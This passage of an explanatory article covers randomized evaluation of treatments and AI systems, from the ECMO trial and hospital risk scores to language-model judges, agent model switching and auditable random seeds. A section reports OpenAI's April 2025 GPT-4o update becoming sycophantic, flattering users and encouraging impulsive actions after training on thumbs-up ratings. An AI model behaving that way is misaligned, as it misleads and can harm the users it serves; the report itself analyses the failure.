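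All 11 babies who had ECMO survived, and the only baby who had conventional treatment died. If the treatments were equally good, any of the 12 babies could have been the one who died, so the chance that it would be the baby on conventional treatment is 1/12, or 8.3%. This calculation ignores how the urn assigned treatments. Another method assumes that each baby's outcome would have been the same on either treatment, and calculates how often the urn would have given ECMO to all 11 survivors, which is 5.1%. Both results are just above 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and both depend on the one baby who died.

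According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020), this extreme imbalance was one reason for a second trial, in Boston, with fixed probabilities. A third followed in the United Kingdom. Later trials confirmed that ECMO works, and it is now a standard treatment. The Michigan design protected the babies in the Michigan trial, but it produced such weak evidence that other newborns got conventional treatment in later trials.

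The controversy also hurt the method's reputation. Researchers rarely used response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials for the next 20 years, and *Response-adaptive randomization* (Zhang, 2014) noted that critics still cited the ECMO trial as a reason to avoid it altogether. Well-known cancer trials such as BATTLE and I-SPY 2 have used it in their designs, but statisticians still debate its benefits and drawbacks.

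Much of the later research is about keeping enough patients on each treatment. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) simulated 10,000 ECMO trials with a newer design. In 99% of them, more than 52 babies got conventional treatment, which gave at least a 94% chance of detecting ECMO's benefit. Every trial with the newer design still gave more babies ECMO than conventional treatment. Play-the-winner was less dependable, giving more babies conventional treatment than ECMO in 114 of its trials.

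Another approach, from *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling*, assigns an initial probability to the treatments being equally good. If this probability is zero, the method is ordinary Thompson sampling, and on the Michigan data the chance of assigning ECMO quickly approaches 100%. If it is one, the chance stays at 50%. Values in between make the design respond more slowly to a few early successes. The analysis of any of these designs still has to correct for the bias that adaptive assignment causes.

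### Risk scores and their successors

Hospitals also use software that predicts outcomes but doesn't recommend treatments. A *risk score* estimates a patient's chance of a bad outcome, and doctors can give extra care to those at high risk. This creates a problem when the hospital updates the score, because treatment changes the outcome the score predicts.

Suppose patients with a certain pattern of test results have a 30% chance of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, under usual care. A new score identifies them, doctors give preventive treatment, and only 15% develop the condition. The hospital then trains an updated score on these records, and it assigns the pattern a 15% risk. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, they will stop treating this group, and its rate will return to 30%. The first score was accurate, but the treatment it prompted made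 the records misleading as training data for the second.

Recording who got the treatment doesn't solve this problem if doctors treated everyone with a high risk score. The records would then include no untreated high-risk patients, and so no direct data on the risk these patients face without treatment.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a *holdout set*, a group of patients whom doctors treat without seeing the risk score. If the hospital picks these patients at random, they are otherwise similar to everyone else. The hospital trains the updated score on their outcomes, which show the risk under usual care.

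The group must be large enough to train a good score, but each additional member loses the benefit of the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express this as a loss function, describe when it has a clear minimum and give methods for estimating the best size, which they demonstrate on a pre-eclampsia score. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose 100,000 patients will come to the hospital and n of them are in the holdout group. Compared with a perfect score, each patient in the group has an average of 0.01 additional bad outcomes, and each other patient has 0.4 / n, because a score trained on more patients makes fewer mistakes. The total is

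additional bad outcomes = 0.01 × n + (100,000 − n) × 0.4 / n.

| Holdout group | In the group | Among other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 | 104 |

The best size for the held-out group is 2,000, or 2% of patients. With four times as many patients it would only double, to 4,000, so a larger health system can hold out a smaller share. The help service could also randomise a smaller share as it grew, because the number of random requests needed for a given precision didn't depend on total traffic.

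The ethical objection is that about 20 people in the example become ill so that the score will work better for others. Fewer people become ill in total than with any other holdout size, but the patients in the holdout group don't share in the gain. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout set is safe and practical. Their argument is most convincing when a score is new and nobody knows whether it helps. Once there is good evidence that the score prevents illness, doctors who ignore it for a random 2% of patients are withholding something they believe is useful.

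A hospital might try to avoid this by holding out only patients near the treatment threshold, for whom the score matters least. But it would then have to update the score without data on untreated high-risk patients, for whom the original problem was worst.

### When a doctor may randomize

Medical ethics usually allows doctors to randomize only under *equipoise*, which means uncertainty about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the relevant uncertainty is that of the expert community. On this view, a doctor who leans toward one treatment may still randomize if well-informed colleagues disagree. Trials would hardly ever be possible if each doctor had to be perfectly undecided, since most doctors have some preference.

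The septic shock trial meets this standard. Guidelines only weakly recommended a large initial dose of fluid and made no specific recommendation about when to start vasopressors, and doctors' practice varied. Peake and colleagues state that equipoise existed between the two approaches. Doctors could also exclude any patient they considered unsuitable, and because they did this before the random draw, it didn't distort the comparison between the groups. An independent committee reviewed the results from the first 500 patients, because equipoise can end during a trial.

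If a deployed system automated this by randomizing only between treatments with nearly equal predicted outcomes, it could randomize when the better treatment is known and fail to randomize when it is uncertain. Suppose large trials have shown that one drug saves 80% of patients and another saves 79%. The difference is small but known, and choosing the second drug would mean one more death per 100 patients. If the best estimates were instead 80% and 70%, each with a margin of error of 15 points, experts could reasonably disagree about which drug is better, even though the estimates are further apart.

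The predictions can also be wrong. Anyone who believed the predicted values of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for doctors would have seen no equipoise and thought a randomized trial unethical. Two treatments can also be equal on one outcome and different on another. In the septic shock trial, 5.0% of patients in the group that got more fluid developed excess fluid in the lungs, compared with 0.6% in the other group, although the median number of days alive and out of the hospital was the same in both.

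Existing disagreement among doctors is a better guide. Suppose half the doctors in a hospital start vasopressors early and half start them late, because of training and habit. If the hospital now makes this choice with a coin toss, patients get the same mix of treatments as before, so they do no worse on average, and the hospital can record the probability of each choice. This works only if the doctors' choices reflect habit. If they start vasopressors early in the patients who need them most, a coin toss ignores useful judgment. The hospital can deal with this as the trial did, by letting doctors exclude patients before the coin toss.

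Randomisation of this kind covers only treatments that some doctors already use, so a treatment that no doctor has tried needs separate evidence before a trial. Equipoise is also hard to maintain when the assignment probabilities change as results come in. By the twelfth baby in the Michigan trial, the urn gave a 92% chance of ECMO, reflecting strong evidence for it, but the next draw could still have assigned a baby to the treatment that seemed worse.

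## Language models and agents

Language models already make random choices as they write, but this randomness rarely helps a later evaluator. It is hard to use even for questions about the text itself, and it doesn't affect most of the other choices in a deployed system.

### Why sampled text is hard to reweight

Suppose the help service wants to replace assistant A with a newer version. The action is now the whole reply. Inverse propensity weighting would multiply each customer's rating by the new version's probability of writing exactly that reply, divided by the old version's probability. If the new version gives each token a probability 5% lower on average, a 200-token reply gets a weight of 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035. The weights have to average 1, so a few rare replies must have very large weights, and a log of ordinary size probably contains none of them.

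*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes this problem and a more basic one: many companies use another company's model through an online interface that doesn't reveal these probabilities.

The help service can run the new version on old requests and read the replies, but it can't find out how customers would have reacted. Evaluators therefore often use another language model to judge the replies. Frauen and colleagues warn that if the judge favors long replies and there are no human ratings to correct it, collecting more judgments makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

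A few human ratings of the old version's replies help correct the judge's errors, but the correction has to account for differences between the versions. Suppose the judge approves 80% of the new version's replies. It is accurate on short replies but approves 20 percentage points too many of the long ones. Only 20% of the old replies were long, so the judge's approval rate for the old version was 4 points too high overall. Subtracting 4 points from the new version's 80% gives 76%. But 70% of the new replies are long, so the right correction is 14 points, and customers would approve only 66%.

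Xiang and colleagues get closer to the right correction by giving more weight to rated replies that resemble the new ones. A program turns each request and reply into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. In its simplest form, the method matches each new reply to the nearest rated one and counts the judge's error on that rated reply once per match. In the example, long replies would get about 70% of the weight.

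This method requires no probabilities, but it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar texts and that every new reply has a close match among the rated ones. In tests on simulated and real data, Xiang and colleagues found it more accurate than the alternatives. One alternative was the doubly robust estimator, whose correction almost vanished in their simulation because nearly all the weights were close to zero.

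### Choices made before the model writes

Most questions about a deployed system concern choices made before the model generates its first token. Operators want to know what would happen with a different model, different instructions, another tool or a stricter safety filter. They usually make these choices by fixed rules or leave them to users.

If a system doesn't record how likely each choice was, evaluators have to estimate it later. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a coaching chatbot that chose a tool and a writing style in each turn. Researchers trained classifiers to estimate the probability of each choice. The estimates differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for styles. An error of 16 points can greatly change the weight given to an uncommon choice. If the true probability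 is 0.36 and the estimate is 0.20, the recorded outcome gets a weight of 5 (1/0.20) instead of 2.8 (1/0.36). The researchers evaluated one turn at a time and made no claim about the long-term value of a coaching policy.

The problem is worse when users choose the model themselves, because their reasons may not appear in the log. Suppose a news app offers two models, C and D, that write either short or detailed summaries of articles. C's summaries are short 70% of the time, and D's are short 20% of the time. Half of the readers are in a hurry, and they approve of 90% of short summaries and 70% of detailed ones. The other half approve of 30% of short summaries and 90% of detailed ones.

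If every hurried reader picks C and everyone else picks D, the log shows an approval rate of 84% for C and 78% for D. If all readers used C, the rate would be 66%, and if they all used D, it would be 76%. Comparing summaries of the same type doesn't remove this bias. Short summaries have an approval rate of 77% in the log but would have 60% across all readers, because most of the people who received them were in a hurry.

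### A small experiment and a rerun

In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) show how to estimate each model's value in this situation from two other sources of data. One is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, which provides ratings unaffected by users' own choice of model. The other is new outputs that the operator generates by running every model on stored contexts, which show what each model would have written.

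Let r(x, m) be the average rating that output m receives in context x during the experiment. The value of model a in context x is then

q(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that model a produces for x.

For the news app, the experiment would give r = 0.60 for short summaries and 0.80 for detailed ones. Rerunning C shows that 70% of its summaries are short, so C's value is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.66. The same calculation for D gives 0.76. Both values are correct, and calculating them doesn't require the large log.

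The proof depends on which readers see each summary. In the experiment, hurried readers are no more likely than others to get C. For a given article and model, the reader's mood doesn't affect what the model writes. The readers who see a particular summary are therefore a fair sample of everyone who might read it, and their average rating applies whichever model wrote it. The rerun shows how often each model would write such a summary.

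The average ratings in the experiment would already give a fair comparison of the models, but with 20 models and 200 ratings, each model has only about ten. The rerun makes better use of these ratings, because a rating of one model's summary also provides information about every other model that might write something similar. The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment and outputs that could have appeared in it.

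The large log can still reduce the error. Jin and Syrgkanis compare several ways of using it. One method trains a single model to predict ratings from both sources, minimizing

(1 − λ) × error on the experiment + λ × error on the log,

and chooses λ by checking predictions against experimental ratings that it set aside. If the log is misleading, λ should be close to 0. Other methods use the log to learn which features of an output matter, or start from predictions based on the log and correct them with the experiment.

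The assumption about the reader's mood limits the theorem to single exchanges. In a conversation, an impatient user might answer the first reply with a curt message, which would change the second reply. The operator can rerun a different model on the first message but can't know how the user would have answered that model's reply. A chatbot that remembers facts about its users also violates the assumption unless those memories are part of the stored context.

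### Results on summaries and code

Jin and Syrgkanis tested the methods on summaries that 20 systems wrote of 48 difficult news articles. A language model judged each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. The researchers simulated four types of reader who valued these qualities differently, and simulated both the log and the experiment by drawing from the same stored summaries.

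Each method then recommended a system for articles it hadn't seen. The table shows the average regret, meaning how far the recommended summary's score fell below the best available score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Records in the log | Ratings in the experiment | Log alone | Experiment alone | Both, with λ chosen by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
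| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

With only 20 randomized ratings, adding the log improved the recommendations. With 200, the experiment alone did slightly better than any method that used the log. The log alone also did well, so users' self-selection caused little harm in this test. Self-selection mattered more when the researchers changed the scoring so that only near-perfect summaries scored highly. Regret, averaged over the same four combinations, was then about 0.048 for the log alone, 0.042 for both sources and 0.038 for the experiment alone.

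In the second test, which used proposed fixes for real software problems, Jin and Syrgkanis varied how much a fix's score depended on whether it worked rather than on qualities such as its size and focus. When whether it worked had little weight, the best results came from learning useful features from the log and fitting them to the experimental scores. When that weight passed about 0.25, methods that used the logged outcomes directly did better. An operator therefore has to decide how to define success before choosing a method.

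Knowing the probabilities didn't always make the estimates more accurate. The experiment chose each of the 20 summarizing systems with probability 1/20, so the doubly robust correction used weights of 20. With 100 randomized ratings, the correction raised the typical error in a system's estimated value from 0.109 to 0.250 for the method that used only the experiment. With 800 ratings, it lowered the error of the log-based method from 0.048 to 0.031. A few hundred randomized ratings may be too few for this kind of correction when there are 20 possible actions.

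The logs and experiments were both simulated, so these tests compare the methods under controlled conditions and don't measure how biased real usage logs are. Jin and Syrgkanis still recommend confirming deployment decisions with a live randomized test.

### Switching models in the middle of a task

Reruns are harder to use with *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or opening web pages. The result of each action determines what the agent sees next. If a router switches to another model halfway through, the rest of the recorded run no longer shows what would have happened.

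*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The study tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, on real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. An agent could take up to 50 steps to fix each problem. After a run ended, the researcher rebuilt the computing environment from the point 30% or 70% of the way through, then let either the same model or the other one continue from there. The study included about 900 runs in total. The rebuilt environments were almost perfect copies, with only one of 11,702 repeated commands returning a different status code.

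The continuations by the same model served as controls because they show how much a run changes without a switch. The table gives the results for the earlier of the two points.

| Model that started | Model that continued | Differed from the original at the first action | Differed at some point | Share of original actions repeated before the first difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 35% | 96% | 27% |
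| Small | Large | 74% | 100% | 3% |
| Large | Large | 6% | 53% | 74% |
| Large | Small | 77% | 98% | 8% |

After an early switch, an evaluator who relied on the original run would judge at least 92% of the remaining actions in situations that never arose. Later switches changed less, presumably because more of the work was already finished when the new model took over.

The controls ran at temperature zero, so they should have repeated the original runs exactly. Yet the small model's continuations differed from the original in over 90% of cases at both points, and the large model's in about half. The likely cause is the kind of rounding difference that Thinking Machines found. A tiny difference can grow because an agent that runs a different command gets different information back. The two models also used different compressed number formats (FP8 and AWQ), so the comparison can't separate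 the effect of the format from that of the model.

Gonuguntla also tested *log stitching*, which predicts the result of a switch from the second model's own recorded run on the same problem. The predictions matched the actual results in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because almost every run failed. Log stitching missed all three actual successes and predicted two that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have made three errors instead of five.

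Five cases are too few to measure how often log stitching fails in general. The evidence that switching affects whether a problem gets solved is also limited. Switching changed the outcome in five of 358 continuations, and no outcome changed in the 359 controls, but the five changes involved only three software problems. If changes were equally likely with and without a switch, all three problems would have changed only after a switch one time in eight.

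The study also used one benchmark, two related models and a small computing budget, and neither model solved more than 3% of the problems on its own. Because of these limits, it doesn't show that log stitching would pick the wrong router for more capable agents, though it does provide strong evidence that recorded actions stop being valid after a switch.

### Randomizing the switch

Reweighting the agent's text would pose the same difficulties as reweighting long replies, and the weights would also multiply over dozens of steps. Randomizing the switch between models avoids both problems. Suppose a coding service normally stays with the small model but, at step 10, switches to the large one with probability 0.1. It records this probability and whether the agent eventually fixes the problem. Each run that switched then counts as ten. Everything the agent does after step 10 is part of the outcome,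 so the evaluator doesn't need the probabilities of the agent's words.

With 10,000 runs, about 1,000 would switch. If 40% of those succeeded, the standard error of that success rate would be about 1.5 percentage points. This estimate applies only to switching at step 10. Evaluating a router that could switch at any of 50 steps would require many more runs, or a rule that randomizes at only a few important steps.

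An operator who can rebuild the environment can restart copies of a run, as Gonuguntla did, instead of using this randomization. This works well for software in an isolated container, but not for an agent that has emailed a customer, because the operator can't return the customer to the moment before the email arrived.

### Simulated environments

An operator that can't make real copies of an environment can train a model to imitate it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built such a simulator in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, using 256 to 744 recorded runs for each task. The tasks included searching for answers to questions, shopping on a simulated website and doing household chores in a text-based world.

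The simulator represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of numbers. The agent under test reads this representation and chooses an action. The simulator then refines random noise step by step into a prediction of the next observation. These steps repeat until the simulator predicts that the task has ended. Another part of the simulator estimates the score. The researchers trained their own representation because general-purpose embeddings can place two texts close together when they differ only in the word "not". The same weakness could affect Xiang and colleagues' method of matching similar replies.

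The logs came from *greedy decoding*, which means running a model at temperature zero. To get more varied runs, Liu and colleagues used two wordings of the instructions and, for some tasks, combined runs from three models. They didn't make the agents choose actions at random.

Greedy decoding affects their comparison with weighting methods because a given model with given instructions then chooses its action with probability 1. The researchers instead used the probability that the model would have given that text under ordinary sampling, which they acknowledge is only a stand-in. If this probability is 0.4 at every step, each weight is 2.5 times too large, and the errors multiply to a factor of about 9,500 after ten steps.

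Agents also didn't always do what they wrote. In one household task, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." That command wasn't available, so the software replaced it with the closest match it found and sent the agent to a cabinet. The correct propensity for going to the cabinet would be the total probability of every text that the software turns into that action.

Weighting did badly, as expected. One doubly robust estimate had a magnitude of about 6 × 10²⁰ for a score that can't exceed 1. This is only weak evidence against weighting in general, because the logs lacked the deliberate randomness that weighting needs.

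The simulator's estimates ranked the agents much better. Their average rank correlation with real results was 0.82, where 1 means a perfect ranking. But most of the rankings compared only five versions of one agent, which took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions at random, so a method could do well just by assuming that more randomness is worse. Liu and colleagues found this problem in a standard comparison method. Before they corrected the method, its correlation was about 0.9 in nearly every case, whatever the agent.

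The simulator's predicted success rates were far too high. In one version of the household tasks, the agent's real success rate fell from 25% with no random actions to 0% when all its actions were random, while the simulator's predictions fell only from 79% to 78%. Training may have contributed, because it used each successful run five times to make up for how few there were. An operator could perhaps use such a simulator to choose which agents to test, but not to predict how often they will succeed.

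The missing probabilities also cause an error in how the simulator weights runs. To imitate a new agent's runs, the method multiplies the frequency of each logged run by the new agent's probability of taking the same actions. Proper weighting would also divide by the old agent's probability, but the method leaves this out because it is unknown. The paper argues that the result is still exact if the simulator has learned the logged runs perfectly, but this isn't true in general. Suppose the old agent searches 80% of the time and clicks 20% of the time, while the new one does each half the time. The products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give the old agent's frequencies of 80% and 20%.

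The new agent chooses its own actions in the simulation, so the error affects how the environment responds to them. The simulator is biased toward pages on which the old agent's usual actions also suit the new one, whereas a real web page doesn't depend on which agent will read it next.

### What OpenAI's test did not measure

A live randomized test doesn't need reconstructed probabilities or simulated environments, but it can still miss a serious problem. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

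The company had run an A/B test of the update on a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage patterns. These results and most of the offline evaluations were good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch because users seemed to like the model.

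OpenAI finished the launch on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Nothing in this account suggests the random assignment failed, and the test may have correctly measured users' higher ratings of the new model. But flattery can earn a thumbs-up, and OpenAI had also used these ratings as a reward when training the update. The test therefore relied partly on a measure that training had already pushed upward. Testing more users would have made the estimate more precise but would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" and promised to improve them. It also said it would block future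 launches over behavior problems even when A/B results looked good.

Language models have an advantage over treatments or advertisements because the log can include the complete reply, so an evaluator who thinks of a new question later can measure a new outcome. Suppose the company had kept 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from each group, and raters later found excessive flattery in 10% of the old model's conversations and 16% of the new one's. The 6-point difference would be about four times its standard error, which is strong evidence from an experiment that had already finished. The log wouldn't show effects outside the conversation, such as whether someone quit a job after the chatbot encouraged them to.

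To measure slower effects, a company can keep a small random group of users on the old version after launch. One percent of 500 million weekly users would be 5 million people, more than enough to compare complaints or later behavior across versions. OpenAI doesn't mention such a group in its account of the launch. It also doesn't say how many users were in the A/B test or how long it ran, so outsiders can't work out how small a difference the test could have detected.

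## Recording random decisions so that they can be repeated

Off-policy evaluation averages over thousands of requests, but a complaint usually concerns only one. If a customer asks why their disputed refund went to assistant A, the help service has to show what happened in that case. It can do this even for a random choice if it kept the right records at the time.

### Determinism, reproducibility and auditability

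*From Accuracy to Auditability* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machine learning in finance, distinguishes three properties. *Computational determinism* means that identical inputs, model and hardware always give identical outputs. *Reproducibility* is weaker and requires only that separate runs agree closely enough to support the same decision. In the help service, a decision is reproducible if running it again from its record gives the same assistant. *Auditability* means that an outsider can reconstruct a past decision and verify it.

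They also tested three language models on extracting facts from 100 invented reports of suspicious transactions. Repeated runs on the same number of chips gave identical text, but moving from one chip to four changed 15% to 18% of the outputs. The extracted names and other details stayed almost the same, so an investigator would probably have made the same decisions.

An auditor may be unable to repeat a decision even when the rule behind it involves no randomness, if the system did not record the rule's inputs. Suppose the help service sends customers to B if they have complained at least twice in the past year, and logs only the customer's ID and the chosen assistant. In March, a customer with one complaint goes to A. In June, an auditor applies the same rule, finds three complaints in the customer database and gets B. The auditor cannot repeat the March decision because the service did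 not log the number of complaints it used.

A random rule can pass the same audit if the service kept the context and the seed, the number that determines every draw of a pseudorandom generator. Despite its title, *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* accepts random methods if the preserved record includes every source of randomness and allows only one possible result.

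### One decision, from draw to repetition

Agarwal and colleagues built this kind of record into the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that chooses among actions and learns from the results. When the software makes a choice, it logs the context, action and propensity under an *event key* that identifies the request. The outcome arrives later, often from a different computer, and the system uses the key to match it to the decision.

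The Decision Service chooses an action in two steps. First, the current policy uses the context to assign a probability to each action. Then a separate piece of code draws an action using a new pseudorandom generator, seeded from the event key and an application ID.

Suppose a hard request arrives at the help service with the event key 48270, and the application ID for routing is 07. The policy gives A a probability of 0.05 and B a probability of 0.95, so a draw below 0.05 means A. To keep the arithmetic short, let the generator multiply the seed by 7,621, add 1, and use the last four digits as a decimal:

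7,621 × 4,827,007 + 1 = 36,786,620,348, so the draw is 0.0348.

The request goes to A. Real generators scramble the seed much more thoroughly, but they are just as repeatable. The record then contains these fields.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event key and application ID | 48270, 07 |
| Context | Hard request, disputed refund, one earlier complaint |
| Policy ID | 12 |
| Action | A |
| Propensity | 0.05 |
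| Outcome, added later | Not resolved |

Six months later, an auditor loads policy 12 and gives it the recorded context. As before, the policy gives A a probability of 0.05, the generator produces 0.0348, and the request goes to A. If the auditor gets a different probability or assistant, some part of the record is wrong or missing. Agarwal and colleagues diagnosed several faults in live systems by finding where a repeated run first differed from the original. In one case, the system had dropped data.

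The seed includes a new key for each request because using the customer's account number instead would give the same customer the same draw every time. It also includes the application ID to separate experiments that run at once. Suppose the service also offers a discount to a random 5% of customers, using the same keys and the same generator. Without the application ID, the hard requests that went to A would be exactly the ones that got the discount, and an analyst couldn't tell whether A or the discount had affected the outcome.

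The propensity used in evaluation should be 0.05 rather than 1, even though the seed determines the choice. The weights work because the draw is unrelated to how well each assistant would do. A good generator breaks any link between the key and the request, so about one hard request in 20 goes to A whatever the customer is like.

A policy that learns requires a longer record because it may depend on the order in which earlier results arrived, and that order can vary when several computers handle them. The Decision Service therefore stores the order in which it processed training events, along with any learning resets, so that an engineer can rebuild each policy as well as repeat its choices. Agarwal and colleagues had not yet tested this with learning spread over several machines.

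### A news site and its logging errors

Microsoft's news site MSN used the Decision Service to choose articles for its home page from a few dozen that editors had selected. The exploration rate was 33%, far higher than in the help service examples, and the system deployed a new policy every five minutes. In a two-week A/B test against the editors' own ordering, clicks per view rose by more than 25% on one segment of the page and by 5.3% on another that had ten times the traffic. Each decision took about 0.2 milliseconds, and the system added 4.9% to the processor time per request.

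As at Yahoo, editors had approved every article that the system could pick at random. Measures of longer-term use, such as visits per user, stayed the same or improved.

Agarwal and colleagues then used MSN's records to measure the effect of logging errors they had encountered in practice. After introducing an error, they trained policies on 80% of a day's data and tested them on the other 20%. With correct data, the estimates from the two parts agreed to within 5%. The table shows the factor by which the two estimates differed after each error.

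| Error | Discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Something overrode 10% of the choices, but the recorded probabilities stayed the same | 3.0 |
| The chosen action appeared among the features used for learning | 8.7 |
| User demographics were available for learning but not for deciding | 2.4 |
| Default values replaced the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Clicks on the two most popular articles arrived before the others | 1.3 |

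An editor can override the policy by locking a breaking story onto the page. If there are 20 articles, the policy might have given this one a probability of 0.33 / 20 = 0.0165. If the log records the editor's choice with the policy's probability, each click on the story gets a weight of about 61, although the true probability of showing it was 1. The faulty load balancer in the help service caused the same kind of error, but it changed the true probability only from 0.05 to 0.04.

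The second error is more damaging because it lets a policy find out which action the system took. Such a policy can "choose" the logged action every time, so every record counts as a match. For the help service's 10,000 hard requests, where A resolved 300 and B resolved 7,600, the estimate would be

(300 / 0.05 + 7,600 / 0.95) / 10,000 = 1.40,

or a success rate of 140%. This is the sum of the two assistants' success rates. With dozens of articles the sum has dozens of terms, which probably explains most of the 8.7-fold discrepancy. An analyst can catch this error by checking the average weight, which would be 2 here instead of 1.

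If the system learns from each click as soon as it arrives, it will favor articles that people click on quickly. The Decision Service therefore waits for a fixed time after every decision, ten minutes at MSN, and if no click has arrived by then, it records the outcome as no click.

### What current systems keep

In finance, Zhou and colleagues describe audit logs that store the exact model weights, settings and random seeds in use when the system refused a loan or reported a suspicious transaction. The entries form a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. The cost of storing and maintaining such records at the scale of a large bank is still an open problem.

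This kind of log is mainly for repeating decisions. An evaluator also needs propensities, and can calculate them later only if the stored model and context are complete. A log with propensities but no seeds is enough for evaluation, but an auditor can't use it to repeat a draw. LiteLLM's sample log lines contain neither propensities nor seeds. The simplest solution is to store both, since they take up only a few bytes.

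### What a seed does not settle

Being able to repeat a random result doesn't make it meaningful. Lenders often explain a refusal by listing the factors that counted most against the applicant. One common method, KernelSHAP, estimates how much each factor counted by trying random combinations of factors. Zhou and colleagues kept a credit model fixed and ran KernelSHAP 30 times for each of 50 applicants, changing only the seed. They measured the overlap between two lists of the top three factors as the number of factors on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

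On a German credit dataset, with 100 random combinations per run, the average overlap between lists was 0.76. Two lists that differ in one factor have an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5, so between about a quarter and a half of all pairs of runs must have given different lists. TreeSHAP, a method that calculates the factors exactly for certain models, gave the same list every time. A bank that stored its seed could reproduce the explanation, but a different seed might have produced a different reason for the same refusal. In the help service, by contrast, the draw is the actual reason the request went to A, and the service can report that.

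A seed also doesn't show that the draw was fair. In the help service example, the key 48270 sent the request to A. With the next key, 48271, the generator gives 0.2448 and the request goes to B. An employee who can choose the key can therefore control which assistant gets the request. Each new key has a one-in-20 chance of sending a hard request to A, so trying 90 keys gives a 99% chance of finding one that does, and a computer can do this almost instantly. The employee could then delete the unused keys, and an auditor who repeated the decision would find nothing wrong.

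This kind of manipulation would also ruin the evaluation. If someone picks keys that send A the easiest of the hard requests, A will look better than it is, just as it would if staff had sent it those requests by hand. The log would still contain the usual propensity of 0.05 and roughly the expected number of requests for A. Comparing the recorded features of the two groups might reveal the manipulation, but not if the employee chose keys based on something the log omits.

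Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) describe in *Accountable Algorithms* how randomness can hide manipulation. If a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, nobody can prove that a single tails was improper, because tails was always possible. Someone who controls the process can repeat the draw until the result is convenient. An operator who can't change the random numbers may still be able to calculate them in advance and order the cases so that the people they prefer get favorable draws.

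In one fraud of this kind, an employee of the association that ran the American lottery game Hot Lotto installed software on the computer that made the drawings and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

### Committing to the draw in advance

Kroll and colleagues propose fixing the rules before anyone knows whom they will affect. Their main tool is a *cryptographic commitment*. The operator runs a file through a mathematical function and publishes the short result. Nobody can work out the file from this result, and the operator can't later substitute another file. When the operator later reveals the file and an opening key, anyone can check that they match the published result.

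The help service could use commitments as follows.

1. Before the month begins, it publishes commitments to its policy's code and to a secret random number.
2. After that, an outside body publishes a random number of its own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a service that does this every few minutes.
3. For each request, the service calculates the seed from both numbers and something that it can't change, such as the customer's account number and the text of the message.
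4. At the end of the month, it opens the commitments for an auditor, who recalculates the draws.

The outside number stops the service from choosing a secret that gives the results it wants. The secret stops customers from working out which wording of a message would get them the better assistant. The customer's own details stop the service from trying one key after another. If some people distrust the outside body, the seed can combine numbers from several sources, and it stays unpredictable as long as at least one source is honest.

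Operators may not want to show an auditor their code or their customers' data. They can instead use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. The operator makes separate commitments to the policy, the inputs and the decision, and then proves that the committed policy, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed decision. If there is a dispute, a court can still order the operator to open the commitments. If the operator refuses or has destroyed the opening key, that would be obvious, and the court could assume that the contents would have hurt the operator's case.

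The article's main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department awarded 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries with few recent immigrants. A computer put the applicants from each country in random order, and the department took the required number from the top of each list. The software appeared to get its random numbers from the operating system, so running it again would have produced different winners. Programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. Some applicants suspected favoritism, and winners risked reprisals from people who saw a visa as a sign that the winner had secretly worked for the United States.

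Publishing the complete code and list of applicants wouldn't have solved these problems. Applicants have a right to privacy, and replacing their names with numbers would let a dishonest official assign the winning numbers to favored people afterwards. Even with both the code and the list, nobody could have checked the draw, because the random numbers were gone.

Kroll and colleagues suggest that the department publish commitments to its software and to the full set of applications. For each application, it would then combine its own committed number, a number from a public ceremony, and a fingerprint of the application. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the committed software and applications produced the announced winners. Each applicant could be sure that the department had followed the rules without seeing anyone else's application.

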